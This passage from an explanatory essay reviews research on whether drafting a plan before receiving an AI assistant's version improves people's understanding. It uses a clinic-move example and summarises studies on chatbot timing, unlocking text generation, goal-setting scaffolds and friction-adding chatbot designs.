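If someone supplies the representation, people spend no effort finding one and can put more into the rest of the task. In the Xerox project, extracting and encoding the data took over 75% of the time, so this could matter a great deal. The manager who gets a plan in seconds could use the hour she saved to phone suppliers. She would then have heard about the refrigerators before the move began, which drafting the plan herself would not have told her. This is probably the best argument for taking the finished plan.

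The Xerox project suggests that an assistant could help the manager more with a diagram showing which steps must wait for others than with a numbered list. The project's final task was to put the course topics in a teachable order. Russell and colleagues show a diagram in which nine constraints are enough to order 16 topics, although 16 topics form 120 pairs. Software that tracked the constraints let the course designers try different sequences, and the designers estimated that they explored about ten times as many as in earlier courses. We have only their estimate, from one project.

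### Reading a plan through what one already knows

The psychologist Gary Klein's data-frame model describes how people respond to new information. A frame is a structure that explains how the facts fit together. Pontis and Blandford, in *Understanding "Influence"*, say it can be a story, a map, a script or a plan. People use a frame to decide which facts matter, and the facts can lead them to change the frame. Even a poor first frame can guide their search until they notice its errors.

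*FOCUS*, a report for the US Army (Sieck, Klein and colleagues, 2007), distinguishes six activities: elaborating a frame, questioning it, preserving it, comparing it with others, seeking a new one and reframing. Suppose the refrigerator supplier stops answering emails. The manager elaborates her frame if she adds a reminder to call, preserves it if she decides that suppliers are always slow, and questions it if she wonders whether the refrigerators will come at all. She reframes if she stops treating the job as a move with a deadline and starts treating it as keeping vaccines cold in two buildings.

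Experience seems to affect whether people ask such questions. Sieck and colleagues gave laypeople and Army information officers a real case from Kosovo, in which Serb students had nearly stopped taking a bus to college after the US reduced its armed escort. Half of the officers asked why the students had stopped, compared with 10% of laypeople and 4% of trained novices. Only three participants guessed the actual reason, that the students' mothers would not let them go, so the officers' advantage was in asking the useful question. A manager with little experience may need a prompt to ask the equivalent question about her plan.

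Sieck and colleagues also warn against expecting software to "directly transmit understanding". People interpret whatever a tool produces through their own frames. This is compatible with calling a plan a frame, because the manager can receive the document and still lack the knowledge to use it as an explanation.

In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), the anthropologist Lucy Suchman argues that plans are resources for action and do not determine it in detail. A canoeist may plan a route through rapids from the bank, but in the water she has to respond to the current, and the purpose of the plan was to put her in a good position to use her skills. On this view, the failure of step five is normal, and the plan should be judged by whether it left the manager in a good position to respond. An assistant's plan could do that if it put ordering the refrigerators before giving notice on the lease.

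### A map of the wrong mountains

The organisational theorist Karl Weick told a story that goes further. A young lieutenant in the Alps sent out a scouting party, and it snowed for two days. The men returned on the third day and explained that they had thought they were lost until one of them found a map in his pocket, which they used to get back. The lieutenant looked at the map and saw that it showed the Pyrenees. DevelopSense's *Maps and plans* (2008) quotes the lesson Weick drew, that "when you are lost, any old map will do", and that plans likewise "animate and orient people". If so, it hardly matters who wrote the manager's plan, or even whether it is right.

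Thomas Basbøll's research, summarised in *Any old map will do meets god is in every leaf* (Gelman, 2012), traces the story to 1972, when the medical researcher Oscar Hechter told it at a conference and credited the biochemist Albert Szent-Györgyi. The immunologist and poet Miroslav Holub published it as a poem in 1977, also with credit. In 1982 Weick and Robert Swieringa printed a nearly word-for-word version as "an incident that happened", without mentioning Holub. Weick disputed the charge of plagiarism and wrote that he had lost the original source, according to a passage quoted in *Another day another plagiarist* (Gelman, 2012). None of this is an independent record of the event.

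The story's lesson also changed as it was retold. Gelman points out that in the earliest versions the map's only clear role was to calm the soldiers, who camped until the snow stopped and then walked back. Those versions would show at most that a wrong map can prevent panic. The story is also subject to selection bias, because soldiers who died following a wrong map could not have told theirs.

Sieck and colleagues collected 14 accounts from coworkers who had got lost while driving, and used them to develop the part of their model that deals with mistaken frames. They describe people "bending the map", or explaining away landmarks that do not match it. The sample was small and self-selected, but it is better evidence than the Alpine story, and it suggests that a wrong plan can also keep people going in the wrong direction.

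Weick's later comments are more careful. In a 1995 passage that Gelman quotes, he writes that leaders should get people moving and make sure they look closely at the cues their actions create. If people do look closely, a flawed plan can start sensemaking, especially when early mistakes do little harm. The manager loses little by phoning a supplier at the wrong time, but if she moves the vaccines too early, she may have to throw them away.

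### Five predictions

Together, these theories give five predictions that experiments could show to be wrong.

1. People who draft a plan before they see the assistant's will later revise it better without help than people who get the assistant's plan immediately. This should hold if they know enough to get part of the draft right and then compare the two versions. The final plan itself need not be any better.

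2. Ten minutes spent on dependencies, assumptions and rejected options will help more than ten minutes spent on wording or layout. If the two kinds of work helped equally on a test of revising the plan, the contextual framework would be in trouble. Recalling the reasons after some forgetting should also help more than repeating them immediately.

3. Delay alone will do little, since people need not think while they wait. A waiting period that asks them to name the riskiest step should do better than one with a progress bar.

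4. People who receive a finished plan will feel that they understand it at least as well as people who drafted one, even where they do worse on a later test. De Bruin, Biwer and colleagues (2023), in *Worth the Effort*, note that learners often experience desirable difficulties as high effort for little learning. Feelings of success are not always misleading, however. Bjork and Bjork mention research on motor skills in which people learned better when they felt they were succeeding.

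5. The benefit of drafting first will be largest for people with moderate experience. A complete newcomer may lack the knowledge to produce anything useful and would do better with a good plan that includes reasons. A real expert may ask about the refrigerators as soon as she reads the list, so that drafting triggers little thinking she would not have done anyway. An experiment that averaged over all three groups could find no effect and miss a substantial one in the middle.

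The fifth prediction is the least certain, because it combines two theories that researchers usually test separately. Productive failure also suggests that newcomers may benefit from drafting, provided they get a good explanation afterwards.

### Where the comparison breaks

In the memory experiments, both groups ended up with the same material, but the manager's own plan would have left out a permit that the assistant included. If she drafts the plan herself and then does badly, the cause could be a poor plan, even if she understands it perfectly. She may also remember her own mistakes well, since producing a wrong answer can strengthen memory for it. Researchers can partly solve this by giving each drafter's plan to a second person, so that both have the same document but only one did the planning.

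A better plan may also be easier to understand. Guan and Rieh cite research by Sharma and Furnas, which found that people taking over a colleague's task had more difficulty building on early, unstructured material than on later, more coherent material. A newcomer's rough draft could therefore be a worse basis for thinking about the move than the assistant's twelve-step plan.

Planning also has no answer key. A student who recalls a passage about sea otters can check her answer against the page. If the manager's plan moves the phone lines first and the assistant's moves them last, either order might be wrong, or both might work. The manager could drop a good idea because the assistant's version looks more professional. The disagreement might also make her think harder about the phones, but she can't rely on it to correct her as a printed passage would.

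Users may also skip the extra work. Students in a laboratory usually stay for the full seven minutes, whereas the manager can type a few random words into a required box or switch to another assistant. Suppose that drafting raises later scores by 10 points among those who take it seriously, and that 30% of users do. The average gain is then 3 points, before counting anyone who gives up on the tool. Comparing people who drafted with those who skipped it would not isolate the effect of drafting, because the drafters may have been more careful to begin with. Bjork and Bjork admit that they once thought, "somewhat naively", that showing students the benefits of desirable difficulties would be enough to get students to use them.

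Readers can see where letters are missing from a text, but a polished plan doesn't show them where the assistant chose between options, such as reopening by a fixed date or vaccinating throughout the move. Guan and Rieh make the same point about AI syntheses, whose users may not see how the system handled conflicting interpretations or what it left out. This limits retrieval practice in particular. The manager could recall all twelve steps and still never think of renting a refrigerator, because the plan didn't mention it. To find that option, she has to come up with alternatives herself or ask the assistant which ones it left out.

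The manager may also not want to learn how to move clinics. Russell and colleagues distinguish tasks that people do once, where they want the best result within a deadline, from recurring tasks, where they want the best return over many rounds. If she will never move a clinic again, an hour spent on understanding is worthwhile only if it helps with this move.

Finally, she will probably still have the assistant when the supplier calls. An unaided test measures what she has learned, but it may exaggerate what she has lost in practice. Researchers could run a second test in which everyone uses the assistant to revise their plans after circumstances change, then compare the results. If people who had drafted first did no better, their extra understanding would have made little difference to that task. If they did better, it would probably be because they noticed the problem sooner or told the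 assistant more of the relevant facts.

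## Experiments on thinking first and getting AI help later

Several research teams have varied when people get an AI assistant, to see whether thinking first helps. These experiments are a fairly direct test of the prediction that drafting first leaves people with a better understanding. The participants wrote essays or listed ideas, and none of them made a plan. But one task resembles the clinic manager's situation, because people had to reach a decision from conflicting documents under a time limit.

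### A city with contaminated water

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to imagine they sat on a city council. (LLMs, or large language models, are the AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.) A company had contaminated the city's water and was offering to deal with the problem if the city dropped its lawsuits and gave up future claims. Each participant had to write an essay explaining whether to accept, using seven documents. Some were useful, such as a leaked estimate of cleanup costs and a government brochure on the chemical. Others were less reliable, and one was an irrelevant interview with the company's founder on his 90th birthday.

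In a 4 × 2 experiment, Zhi and colleagues randomly assigned people to have a chatbot for the first third of the session, the last third, all of it, or none of it, and gave them either ten or thirty minutes. Ten minutes was tight and thirty was comfortable, since people in a pilot study without a time limit took about twenty minutes on average. The chatbot could answer questions about all seven documents. The researchers registered their analysis in advance.

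Among people given thirty minutes, those who had the chatbot first and those who had it last both spent ten minutes with it and twenty without. Because only the order differed, the comparison is useful for anyone deciding whether to draft before asking for help.

Essays earned a point for each valid argument from a list drawn up beforehand, each reference to a document and each judgment of whether a source was trustworthy. They lost a point for each invented fact, writing error or repeated argument. Afterwards, people wrote down the main idea of every document they could remember. A correct summary earned one point and a partly correct summary earned half a point. There were seven documents, so the highest possible recall score was seven.

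| When people had the chatbot | Essay, 10 minutes | Essay, 30 minutes | Recall, 10 minutes | Recall, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 1.96 | 2.23 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 1.85 | 2.03 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 1.94 | 2.56 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 2.11 | 2.99 |

People who had the chatbot from the start wrote the best essays when given ten minutes, but those who began without it did best when given thirty. The extra twenty minutes added 3.9 points for people who got the chatbot late and 3.0 for those who never had it, but only 1.2 for those who had it throughout and 0.7 for those who had it only at the start. There is strong evidence that the effect of when people had the chatbot depended on how much time they were given (p < 0.001).

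The evidence that particular groups differed is weaker. In their abstract, Zhi and colleagues write that AI from the start "impaired" performance when people had enough time, but in the results section they describe the lower essay scores as a trend, because no two of the thirty-minute groups differed significantly. On average, the two groups that began with the chatbot scored about 1.2 points lower than the two that began alone. The published standard errors imply a margin of error of roughly 0.8 points either way, so the difference is probably real. But Zhi and colleagues do not report this comparison, and choosing how to group results after seeing them can easily produce an impressive gap.

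The benefit of early AI under time pressure is also less certain than it looks. In the ten-minute condition, the only two significant differences in essay score were comparisons with the group that got the chatbot last, with little more than three minutes left. In that group, 38% said they made little or no use of it. The groups that began with the chatbot also scored higher than the group that never had one, but those gaps could be due to chance. Still, if the manager has ten minutes to prepare for a meeting about the move, these results give her no reason to spend most of them drafting alone.

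### Reading less and remembering less

Among people given thirty minutes, those who had the chatbot throughout remembered about two of the seven documents, significantly fewer than the three remembered by those who never had it. The group that had the chatbot first also remembered less than the group without it, but this difference was not significant. People who got the chatbot late fell in between and did not differ significantly from any other group. These results are reasonable evidence that constant access reduced recall, but only weak evidence that starting alone protects it.

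Differences in reading may explain the gap. While writing, people with constant access to a chatbot opened 2.4 documents on average, compared with 3.6 for people without one. Someone who reads a summary of a document, or asks one question about it, has less to remember than someone who reads the whole thing. If so, the remedy might be to read the sources, whether or not one drafts anything first. For the manager, the sources would be the lease, the inspection rules and the refrigerator supplier's terms of delivery, and with an assistant she could easily skip all of them.

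People with constant access to AI were also worse at judging which documents to trust. With thirty minutes, they judged 34% correctly, compared with 44% for people without it. Zhi and colleagues advise caution about this result because the effect of timing was modest and did not appear when people judged whether a document was relevant or which side it took.

They also tested comprehension directly by asking people to mark eight statements about the facts in the documents as right or wrong. The timing of chatbot access made no difference to their scores. However, average scores ranged from 50% to 59%, and guessing would give about 50%, so the test may have been too hard to reveal a difference in understanding.

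The groups hardly differed in how they rated their own critical thinking afterwards. This fits the prediction that people who receive finished-looking output will not notice that they have understood less, although how people rate their critical thinking is only loosely related to how they would rate their understanding of these documents.

### Seeing more arguments and using fewer

The chatbot's answers to people who had it for all thirty minutes contained 6.7 valid arguments on average, but their essays contained only 4.4. People who got it late saw 3.7 arguments in its answers but wrote essays with 5.3.

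Zhi and colleagues also counted the arguments in each essay that did not appear in the chatbot's answers. People without AI made 2.1 more of these arguments when given thirty minutes instead of ten, and people who got the chatbot late made 1.8 more. The increase was only 0.3 for people who had the chatbot first and 0.1 for people who had it throughout. Zhi and colleagues suggest that the chatbot's answers anchored people, who settled on a direction early and then explored less. Most people who had the chatbot from the start used it to summarise documents or check facts rather than to write the essay, so even fairly careful use may have had this effect.

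The count probably exaggerates the difference, though, because an argument someone thought of herself counted as overlapping if the chatbot also mentioned it. People without a chatbot could not lose any arguments from their count this way.

Working alone also had a drawback, because it left people's arguments more one-sided. Zhi and colleagues measured one-sidedness as the difference between the number of arguments for the company's offer and the number against it. Among people given thirty minutes, the difference was 4.4 for those who never had the chatbot and 3.4 for those who got it late, though both groups made about the same number of arguments. Eight people in the late group had written only arguments against the offer before they got the chatbot. They then added an average of about two arguments in favour, which had also appeared in the chatbot's answers.

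One participant read the documents, decided and wrote the essay before asking the chatbot whether the city should accept. The chatbot listed advantages of accepting, and the final essay included two of them, immediate financial relief and an end to the litigation. The manager could do the same by writing her own order of steps and then asking the assistant for the best reasons to do them differently. But a more balanced essay does not show that its writer reconsidered. This participant had already decided and asked for the pros and cons to strengthen the argument.

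### Unlocking the text generator with an argument

In Zhi and colleagues' study, the late group got the chatbot at a fixed time, whether or not they had thought of anything by then. Su and colleagues instead made access depend on what the writer had done. Their 398 participants wrote an essay of at least 200 words about the four-day working week, using summaries of two sources in favour and two against.

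In the Engage-to-Unlock condition, writers could talk to an assistant from the start, but only in a "Teach-me" mode that guided them without writing the essay. The "Tell-me" mode, which would write text for them, unlocked once the draft contained a position and at least one supporting argument. A language model checked the draft, and a circle on the screen filled as the writer got closer to unlocking it. Of the 107 people in this condition, 98 unlocked the "Tell-me" mode.

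A similar assistant would discuss the move with the manager immediately. It would show its twelve steps only after she had written down what mattered most, such as continuing to vaccinate throughout, and given a reason for at least one scheduling choice.

If people do better under this rule, it may be because they had to form an argument or only because they got the text generator later. To separate these explanations, Su and colleagues added a matched-delay group, in which each person was due to get the text generator after the same amount of time as someone in the unlocking group, whatever they had written by then. Of two other groups, one had a standard chatbot that would write text from the start, and the other had no AI.

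| | Unlocked by own argument | Matched delay | Standard chatbot | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts sent | 7.70 | 5.40 | 3.35 | none |
| Share of the essay copied word for word from the AI | 27% | 25% | 47% | none |
| Minutes spent writing | 28.0 | 27.6 | 23.3 | 22.6 |
| Minutes spent judging passages afterwards | 17.4 | 20.3 | 22.2 | 21.0 |

People who had to unlock the text generator sent significantly more prompts than people in either of the other AI groups. They also reported more effort than people with the standard chatbot (5.2 versus 4.5 on a seven-point scale), but not significantly more frustration. So people tolerated this requirement reasonably well, at least when paid $30 for about an hour.

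The smaller amount of AI text is harder to interpret. The standard chatbot had no guiding mode, so the groups differed in the kind of help they had as well as its timing. Of the 107 people in this condition, 98 unlocked the text generator, but only 46 ever asked it for anything. For the other 61, the experiment mostly compared a chatbot that guided them with one that could write for them. People with matched delays had the same guiding mode and copied just as little, so requiring an argument did not reduce copying any further.

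Copying less is also only a change in behaviour, and it may not reflect better understanding. The manager could question each of the assistant's twelve steps before pasting them in, or type her own version without paying attention.

### Judging faster without judging better

Participants judged eight AI-written passages, half of which contained errors. Their overall accuracy was between 62% and 66%, with no significant differences between the groups. People in each of the AI groups noticed only about half of the flawed passages.

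Su and colleagues did find a difference in how well people explained the flaws they noticed. People who had unlocked the text generator through their own work correctly identified the type of error in 90% of these cases, compared with 84% for people with matched delays and 78% for people with the standard chatbot. Only the difference from the standard chatbot was significant. This measure excludes flaws people missed, and the groups may have noticed different flaws, some easier to explain than others. The unlocking group noticed and correctly explained 44% of all the flawed passages, compared with 45% for the group with matched delays and 38% for the group with the standard chatbot. The unlocking group did not differ significantly from either of the others on this measure.

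However, the unlocking group finished judging the passages almost five minutes sooner than people with the standard chatbot and almost three minutes sooner than people with matched delays. Su and colleagues suggest that these writers had already done some of the thinking that the second task required. This is plausible because the sources stayed open. People who understood them poorly could make up for it by rereading, so poor understanding might affect their speed more than their accuracy.

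But the people without AI had also done all of their own thinking, and they took 21 minutes, nearly as long as people with the standard chatbot. Forming one's own argument therefore does not seem to be enough to make judging faster. The conversations with the guiding assistant may have made the difference. Or people who had spent five extra minutes on the essay may have hurried through the rest of the session, since total time was almost identical in the unlocking and standard chatbot groups. The matched group also spent longer on the essay but sped up less, which counts against that explanation, although the comparison is not clean.

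Su and colleagues recruited the matched group later, so its members may have differed from the others in ways unrelated to the assistant. A timer stopped working after 20 minutes, so 14 of the 94 people in the matched group never got the text generator they were supposed to get. Su and colleagues kept them in the analysis, which avoids removing people with long delays but makes the two groups' access to the generator less similar.

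The unlocking rule had one possible drawback. Writers under this rule included significantly fewer counterclaims, the points an opponent might make, than people with the standard chatbot. Zhi and colleagues also got one-sided essays from people working alone. Together, these results suggest that thinking first may lead people to build a case and neglect the objections. In a plan, the neglected objections could be ways for it to fail, such as a late delivery.

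### Three ideas before the AI

Both studies build on an earlier experiment about coming up with ideas. In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people for points supporting a health claim, such as that urine does not soothe a jellyfish sting. Half could use GPT-4 immediately, and the other half had to save three ideas of their own first.

People who began alone submitted ideas that shared fewer words with the AI's, and Qin and colleagues describe these ideas as more original. But the procedure almost guarantees this result, because this group had to write three ideas before seeing the AI's, so on average three of their 5.6 ideas could not have been copied. This requirement may also explain why they submitted more ideas than the other group, which averaged 3.9, though the difference was not quite significant. The variety of each person's ideas did not differ reliably between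 the groups.

The timing made a larger difference to how people felt. Those who began alone felt more in control (4.4 against 3.4 on a seven-point scale) and more like the author of the result (5.0 against 4.0). One person who had the AI from the start said, "I didn't feel like I was writing the essay at all." People who used the AI immediately also became less confident in their creativity during the task, while the others stayed about as confident.

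A manager who regards a plan as her own may take more responsibility for fixing it. But Qin and colleagues did not test what participants understood. They also told participants not to worry about whether their ideas were factual, so someone could have felt ownership of false claims.

### Waiting for the assistant

The prediction that delay alone will do little looks right for short waits. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, had 240 people do writing and advice tasks with an assistant that took two, nine or twenty seconds to begin each answer. The length of the wait did not detectably change how people worked with the assistant. But people who waited two seconds rated the answers less thoughtful and less useful than people who waited longer, even though the same model wrote them all.

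People often took the delay as a sign that the AI was deliberating. So a pause meant to make the manager examine the clinic plan more closely might only make her trust it more.

Longer waits don't guarantee thinking either. In Su and colleagues' matched group, 60 people received the text generator before they submitted their essays. When they received it, 38 (63%) had not yet written both a position and a supporting argument, and 16 had written nothing. Some may have been reading or thinking without typing, but a designer could not have identified them from the delay alone.

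However, Zhi and colleagues' late group also faced only a delay, and with thirty minutes they wrote essays as good as any other group's. They had documents to read and an essay to write while they waited, so most of them started working. The prediction should probably be narrowed to say that delay does little when people can sit it out, but a long delay can work when they have a task to do in the meantime and no easy way around the wait.

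Both experiments made it hard to get around the wait for AI help. Zhi and colleagues told people not to use other tools and warned them that leaving the page would trigger an alert, and Su and colleagues stopped them from pasting in text from other windows. Outside a laboratory, the manager could switch to another assistant.

### Whether drafting first improves understanding

It is fairly clear that people who have to begin without AI copy less, feel more ownership of the result and, when they have time, often make better use of it. The evidence that they also understand more is much weaker. Zhi and colleagues found no effect on comprehension, and only constant access to AI clearly reduced recall. In Su and colleagues' experiment, people judged passages faster after working for access to the text generator, but not more accurately.

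Other researchers have tested what people can do later without the assistant. In a mathematics experiment that Zhi and colleagues describe, students did better on a test if they tried practice problems before seeing an AI's explanations. This resembles the result for programmers who tried a problem before searching the internet. In *Think first, ChatGPT later*, Wong and Qiu (2026) found that students who had generated their own ideas before using ChatGPT were the most creative on a later task without it, more so than even students who had never used it. In *Borrowed or kept?* (2026), people told to adopt an AI's output reasoned worse afterwards than people who had never used it, but people who had committed to a position before consulting the AI did not.

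These later tests are encouraging for drafting first, but they mostly measured general skills, and none required revising a plan.

However, *The Hidden Cost of Human-First Collaboration* (2026) questions whether going first still helps once people are elaborating an idea, because their own starting point may anchor them. If the manager first decides that the clinic must reopen on a fixed date, she may ask the assistant only for better ways to meet it. She would understand her plan very well but not consider keeping the old building for another month.

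Prior knowledge might determine which of these effects matters more, but these experiments provide little evidence on this. Zhi and colleagues deliberately chose a task that required no specialist knowledge, and Qin and colleagues did not control for what people already knew about sleep or jellyfish.

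## Experiments that ask users for goals, drafts or closer reading

Designers can make people think while leaving an assistant available throughout, by asking the user for something along the way, such as a goal, a rough answer or a guess at the next line of code. In 2026 a team at Microsoft tested one such design on office workers writing realistic briefs, and Chen and Gero compared six designs on very short writing tasks. Both experiments measured what people remembered and how they felt about the assistant, and the two results did not always match.

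### Goals first, then parts

In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Viktor Kewenig, Lev Tankelevitch and colleagues had 297 people in the US write two briefs with an AI assistant. One brief advised a city on whether to give its employees a four-day week. The other advised a consulting firm's client on how to introduce hybrid work. Everyone had a chat window and an editable document, and 144 of the participants had only those two tools.

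For the first brief only, the other 153 also had a two-panel scaffold. After a person typed a request, the first panel asked for the message, the intended reader, the intended effect on that reader, the main objective and the level of detail. Once the person had settled these, the second panel offered ways of analysing the problem, a structure for the brief and a space for points that needed special care. People could edit all of this or ask for different options. The assistant wrote a draft only after these steps.

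An AI model generated the options in both panels from the person's request and earlier choices. For the clinic, the first panel might offer "reopen by 1 March" and "keep vaccinating throughout" as goals, and the manager would pick one. She would at least see that she had a choice, which her twelve-step list never showed. But picking a goal from a menu takes less thought than coming up with one, and a menu can leave out the goal she needs.

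Everyone then wrote the second brief without the panels, which tested whether people who had used them would work differently afterwards.

### Slightly better briefs

An AI judge, GPT-5.4, scored every brief from 1 to 4 on seven criteria. First briefs written with the panels averaged 2.99, compared with 2.90 for the others. The effect size was 0.29 (Hedges' *g*, a version of *d* with a small correction for sample size), so a randomly chosen brief from the panel group would score higher than one from the other group about 58% of the time. On the second brief, when nobody had panels, the effect size was 0.21.

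People with the panels spent 27.8 minutes on the first brief, compared with 16.4 minutes for people without them. Both groups spent just under 11 minutes on the second brief.

The result for the first brief is weak evidence about the writers' thinking. The assistant also received their choices in the panels, so it may have written a better draft simply because it had more detailed instructions. The second brief provides better evidence. Kewenig and colleagues scored everyone's prompts for how clearly they stated a goal and how far they divided the task into parts. People who had used the panels averaged 14.4 out of 39, compared with 11.1 for the rest.

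On the second brief, however, 40% of people pasted in the wording of the task instead of writing their own prompt, although the best briefs could earn a £20 bonus. The researchers gave these prompts a score of zero. Even among people who had just used the panels to set goals carefully, 37% did this, compared with 44% of the others. Without the pasted prompts, the published averages work out at about 23 for people who had used the panels and 20 for the others, so the panels seem to have affected how people wrote prompts as well as whether they wrote them.

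It is also unclear how much better the panel group's briefs were. Pairs of human raters scored 107 briefs and gave the panel group an advantage of 0.44 points on the first brief and 0.43 on the second. The AI judge's scores for the same briefs differed by only 0.07 points each time, which could easily be chance. The human raters saw the briefs with their formatting, while the AI judge saw plain text. Kewenig and colleagues had removed the formatting because briefs written with the panels had more headings, which raised the AI judge's scores. Headings may have raised the human raters' scores too.

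The raters saw the largest difference, more than a point, in feasibility, which covered the steps, timeline, responsibilities and measures of success. Feasibility is the criterion closest to planning, so the difference, if real, would matter a good deal for the clinic. But the AI judge's scores showed almost no difference in feasibility in those briefs. The team did not register its analysis in advance, and it switched to plain text after a first round of scoring. The switch was sensible, but preregistration is meant to settle such decisions beforehand. The panels probably improved the briefs a little, and the evidence does not support a more precise claim.

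### Naming the topic three days later

Three days after the session, Kewenig and colleagues asked people what each of their briefs had been about.

| | Used the panels for the first brief | Never had the panels |
|---|---|---|
| Named the topic of the first brief | 64.6% | 45.6% |
| Named the topic of the second brief | 54.4% | 38.0% |

Three days later, most people without the panels could not say that they had written about a four-day week or hybrid work. Both differences were statistically significant but imprecise. With about 80 people in each group, the margin of error is roughly 15 points either way, so the true difference for the first brief could be anywhere from a few points to more than 30.

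Only 159 people answered the survey, about half of those invited. The two groups returned at nearly the same rate, and filling in the missing answers statistically gave similar results. Dropouts are therefore less likely to explain the difference, but the panels may still have affected which kinds of people came back.

Naming a topic is also a very easy test. The manager could pass by saying "moving the clinic". The survey also asked people to write down everything they remembered about each proposal and to tick the benefits they had discussed. Those answers would have been much more informative, but the published analysis covers only the topics. The scoring was lenient too, because people got credit for naming the topic of the other brief, in case they had mixed up the order. Someone who remembered only the first brief could write its topic twice and get both answers right, so the result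 for the second brief may partly repeat the result for the first.

Both groups had an AI assistant, so the experiment cannot show whether people with the panels remembered as much as they would have after writing the briefs themselves. Chen and Gero did include that comparison.

### Six less convenient chatbots

Chen and Gero had 24 people write eight paragraphs of 50 to 80 words on subjects such as nuclear power and universal basic income. Each person wrote one with an ordinary chatbot, one without AI and one with each of six altered chatbots:

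- User Echo made people write their own tentative answer before the chatbot replied. It then commented on their answer and added to it.
- Think Multiplier accepted only prompts of at least 20 words, and its replies were at most about half as long as the prompt.
- Less is More replied with one sentence at a time.
- Elenchus, named after Socrates' method of questioning, replied only with questions.
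- Timer Lockout hid the reply until people moved a slider, showed it for 15 seconds and then hid it again. People could not copy the text.
- Hold Reveal blurred the reply unless people held down the keys 1, 2, 9 and 0 together, which took both hands.

After each paragraph, people rated their workload and how strongly they felt that the writing was their own. At the end of the session, they did 50 simple sums to clear their short-term memory and then wrote down what they could remember of all eight paragraphs, with the topics as reminders. Two researchers scored how much of each paragraph people recalled.

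| Condition | Workload above the ordinary chatbot | Sense of ownership (1 to 5) | Share of the paragraph recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | | 2.00 | 38% |
| User Echo | 2.13 | 3.04 | 45% |
| Less is More | 4.56 | 3.38 | 59% |
| Hold Reveal | 4.55 | 3.00 | 61% |
| Think Multiplier | 5.73 | 3.92 | 61% |
| Timer Lockout | 5.65 | 3.21 | 67% |
| Elenchus | 5.59 | 4.25 | 78% |
| No AI | 3.44 | 4.71 | 88% |

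All six designs raised workload and ownership, and added 2 to 3.5 minutes to a task that took 3.2 minutes with the ordinary chatbot. Five improved recall. The sixth, User Echo, showed a seven-point gain that could be chance, though with so few people the true gain could be as large as 24 points.

In a final test, people tried to pick out a sentence they had written from three alternatives, one of them a paraphrase. With the ordinary chatbot, 63% chose correctly. Less is More raised this to 100% and Elenchus to 96%. No other condition made a reliable difference. Each person answered only one such question per condition.

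People who wrote without AI remembered more, finished sooner and felt more ownership than with any of the six chatbot designs. Their workload was also lower than with every design except User Echo. For a paragraph of opinion that needs no research, writing without a chatbot seems more effective than adding friction to one. But Chen and Gero did not have anyone judge the quality of the paragraphs, and planning a clinic move requires facts that the manager may not have, such as the need for a permit.

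### People remember the sentences they wrote

User Echo is the closest of the six to the advice to draft first and ask the AI later, but its result was weak. Chen and Gero suggest this was because people contributed an idea at the start, but the chatbot then gave them fairly complete text that they could use unchanged. Elenchus never gave them any text to use, and Less is More gave them single sentences that they had to assemble.

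This could also explain why Timer Lockout and Hold Reveal improved recall even though neither required users to think about the subject. Both made copying impossible or impractical. One participant said of Timer Lockout, "I just wrote it myself." If so, the benefit may have little to do with hiding the reply, and disabling copy and paste might have achieved most of it with less irritation. Chen and Gero did not test that separately.

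Difficulty itself is a poor explanation for the differences in recall. Although a higher workload tended to go with better recall among the six designs, people who wrote without AI had the best recall and a lower workload than with five of the six designs. This fits older research on the generation effect, in which producing words helped memory but making the task harder did not help further.

The recall test favours people who wrote their own sentences, because participants had to recall the paragraph they had submitted. Someone who thought carefully about nuclear power and then let the chatbot word her argument might remember her reasons and still score badly. If the manager drafted her own order of steps and then adopted the assistant's list, a test of her memory for the list would not measure whatever she had learned from drafting. Neither team reported testing how well people remembered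 their reasons.

### Effort on the task and effort on the interface

Chen and Gero's interviews suggest what participants were putting their effort into. One participant found Elenchus helpful because its questions were "giving directions on what you can think about". The same person said that when Timer Lockout and Hold Reveal hid the text, the problem became "how to deal with this sudden loss of info". Holding down four keys occupied both hands, so people could not scroll properly.

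A design that counts words also rewards users who put their effort into getting around it. One participant reached Think Multiplier's 20-word threshold by typing strings of repeated letters, and another pasted the chatbot's earlier replies into new prompts.

Other people responded to a limit by planning. Less is More gave only one-sentence replies, so people had to divide up the task themselves to get a paragraph. They sent six prompts on average, compared with two for the ordinary chatbot. One person asked for a thesis statement, then the first claim, an explanation, evidence and examples. Another asked separately for the advantages of nuclear power, its disadvantages and how to overcome them. In Kewenig and colleagues' experiment, an AI model instead suggested the parts and people chose among them. Dividing up the task oneself seems more likely to build understanding, but the two experiments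 used such different tasks and tests that their results don't show whether it does.

The same design could also help one person and annoy another. One participant using Elenchus already knew what to argue and wanted "information or things to back up my thoughts", so more questions only got in the way. An assistant that replied to the manager's request with "What has to be ready before the vaccines leave the old building?" would be asking a good question if she were still working out the plan. But if she had already worked that out and only wanted to know how long a refrigerator takes to cool down, the question would reasonably annoy her.

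By this standard, the panels in Kewenig and colleagues' experiment look worse than their contents suggest. They covered goals and structure, which belong to the task, but the ratings that rose most were for the burden of prompting and managing the AI, trouble keeping track of ideas, frustration and feeling rushed. Ratings for the difficulty of the topic, of developing arguments and of structuring the brief rose less, and not significantly. People may have experienced stating a goal as filling in another form, or they may have counted it as "prompting" because they did it in a panel. In unsystematic comments, some said they had to specify too much up front and needed more help revising the draft.

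### Reasoning through code before seeing it

Programmers have a similar problem when an assistant gives them a working program and they don't read it closely. *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code* (Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested ways of making learners engage with such code. One design, Lead-and-Reveal, showed each line of the AI's program only after the learner had reasoned about the next step. In another, Trace-and-Predict, learners stepped through the finished program and had to predict the values of its variables at certain points.

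Neither design significantly improved performance over ordinary access to the code. Lead-and-Reveal took 1.82 times as long and Trace-and-Predict 2.66 times. But people who used Lead-and-Reveal judged their own ability more accurately and did not report a higher workload.

That is a different benefit from learning more. A manager who realizes she does not understand the order of her twelve steps can ask about it before she gives notice on the lease. An assistant could apply the same method to the plan by revealing one step at a time and asking her to predict each step before she sees it. If the result carried over, this would nearly double the time it takes.

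### Why the more useful version can feel less helpful

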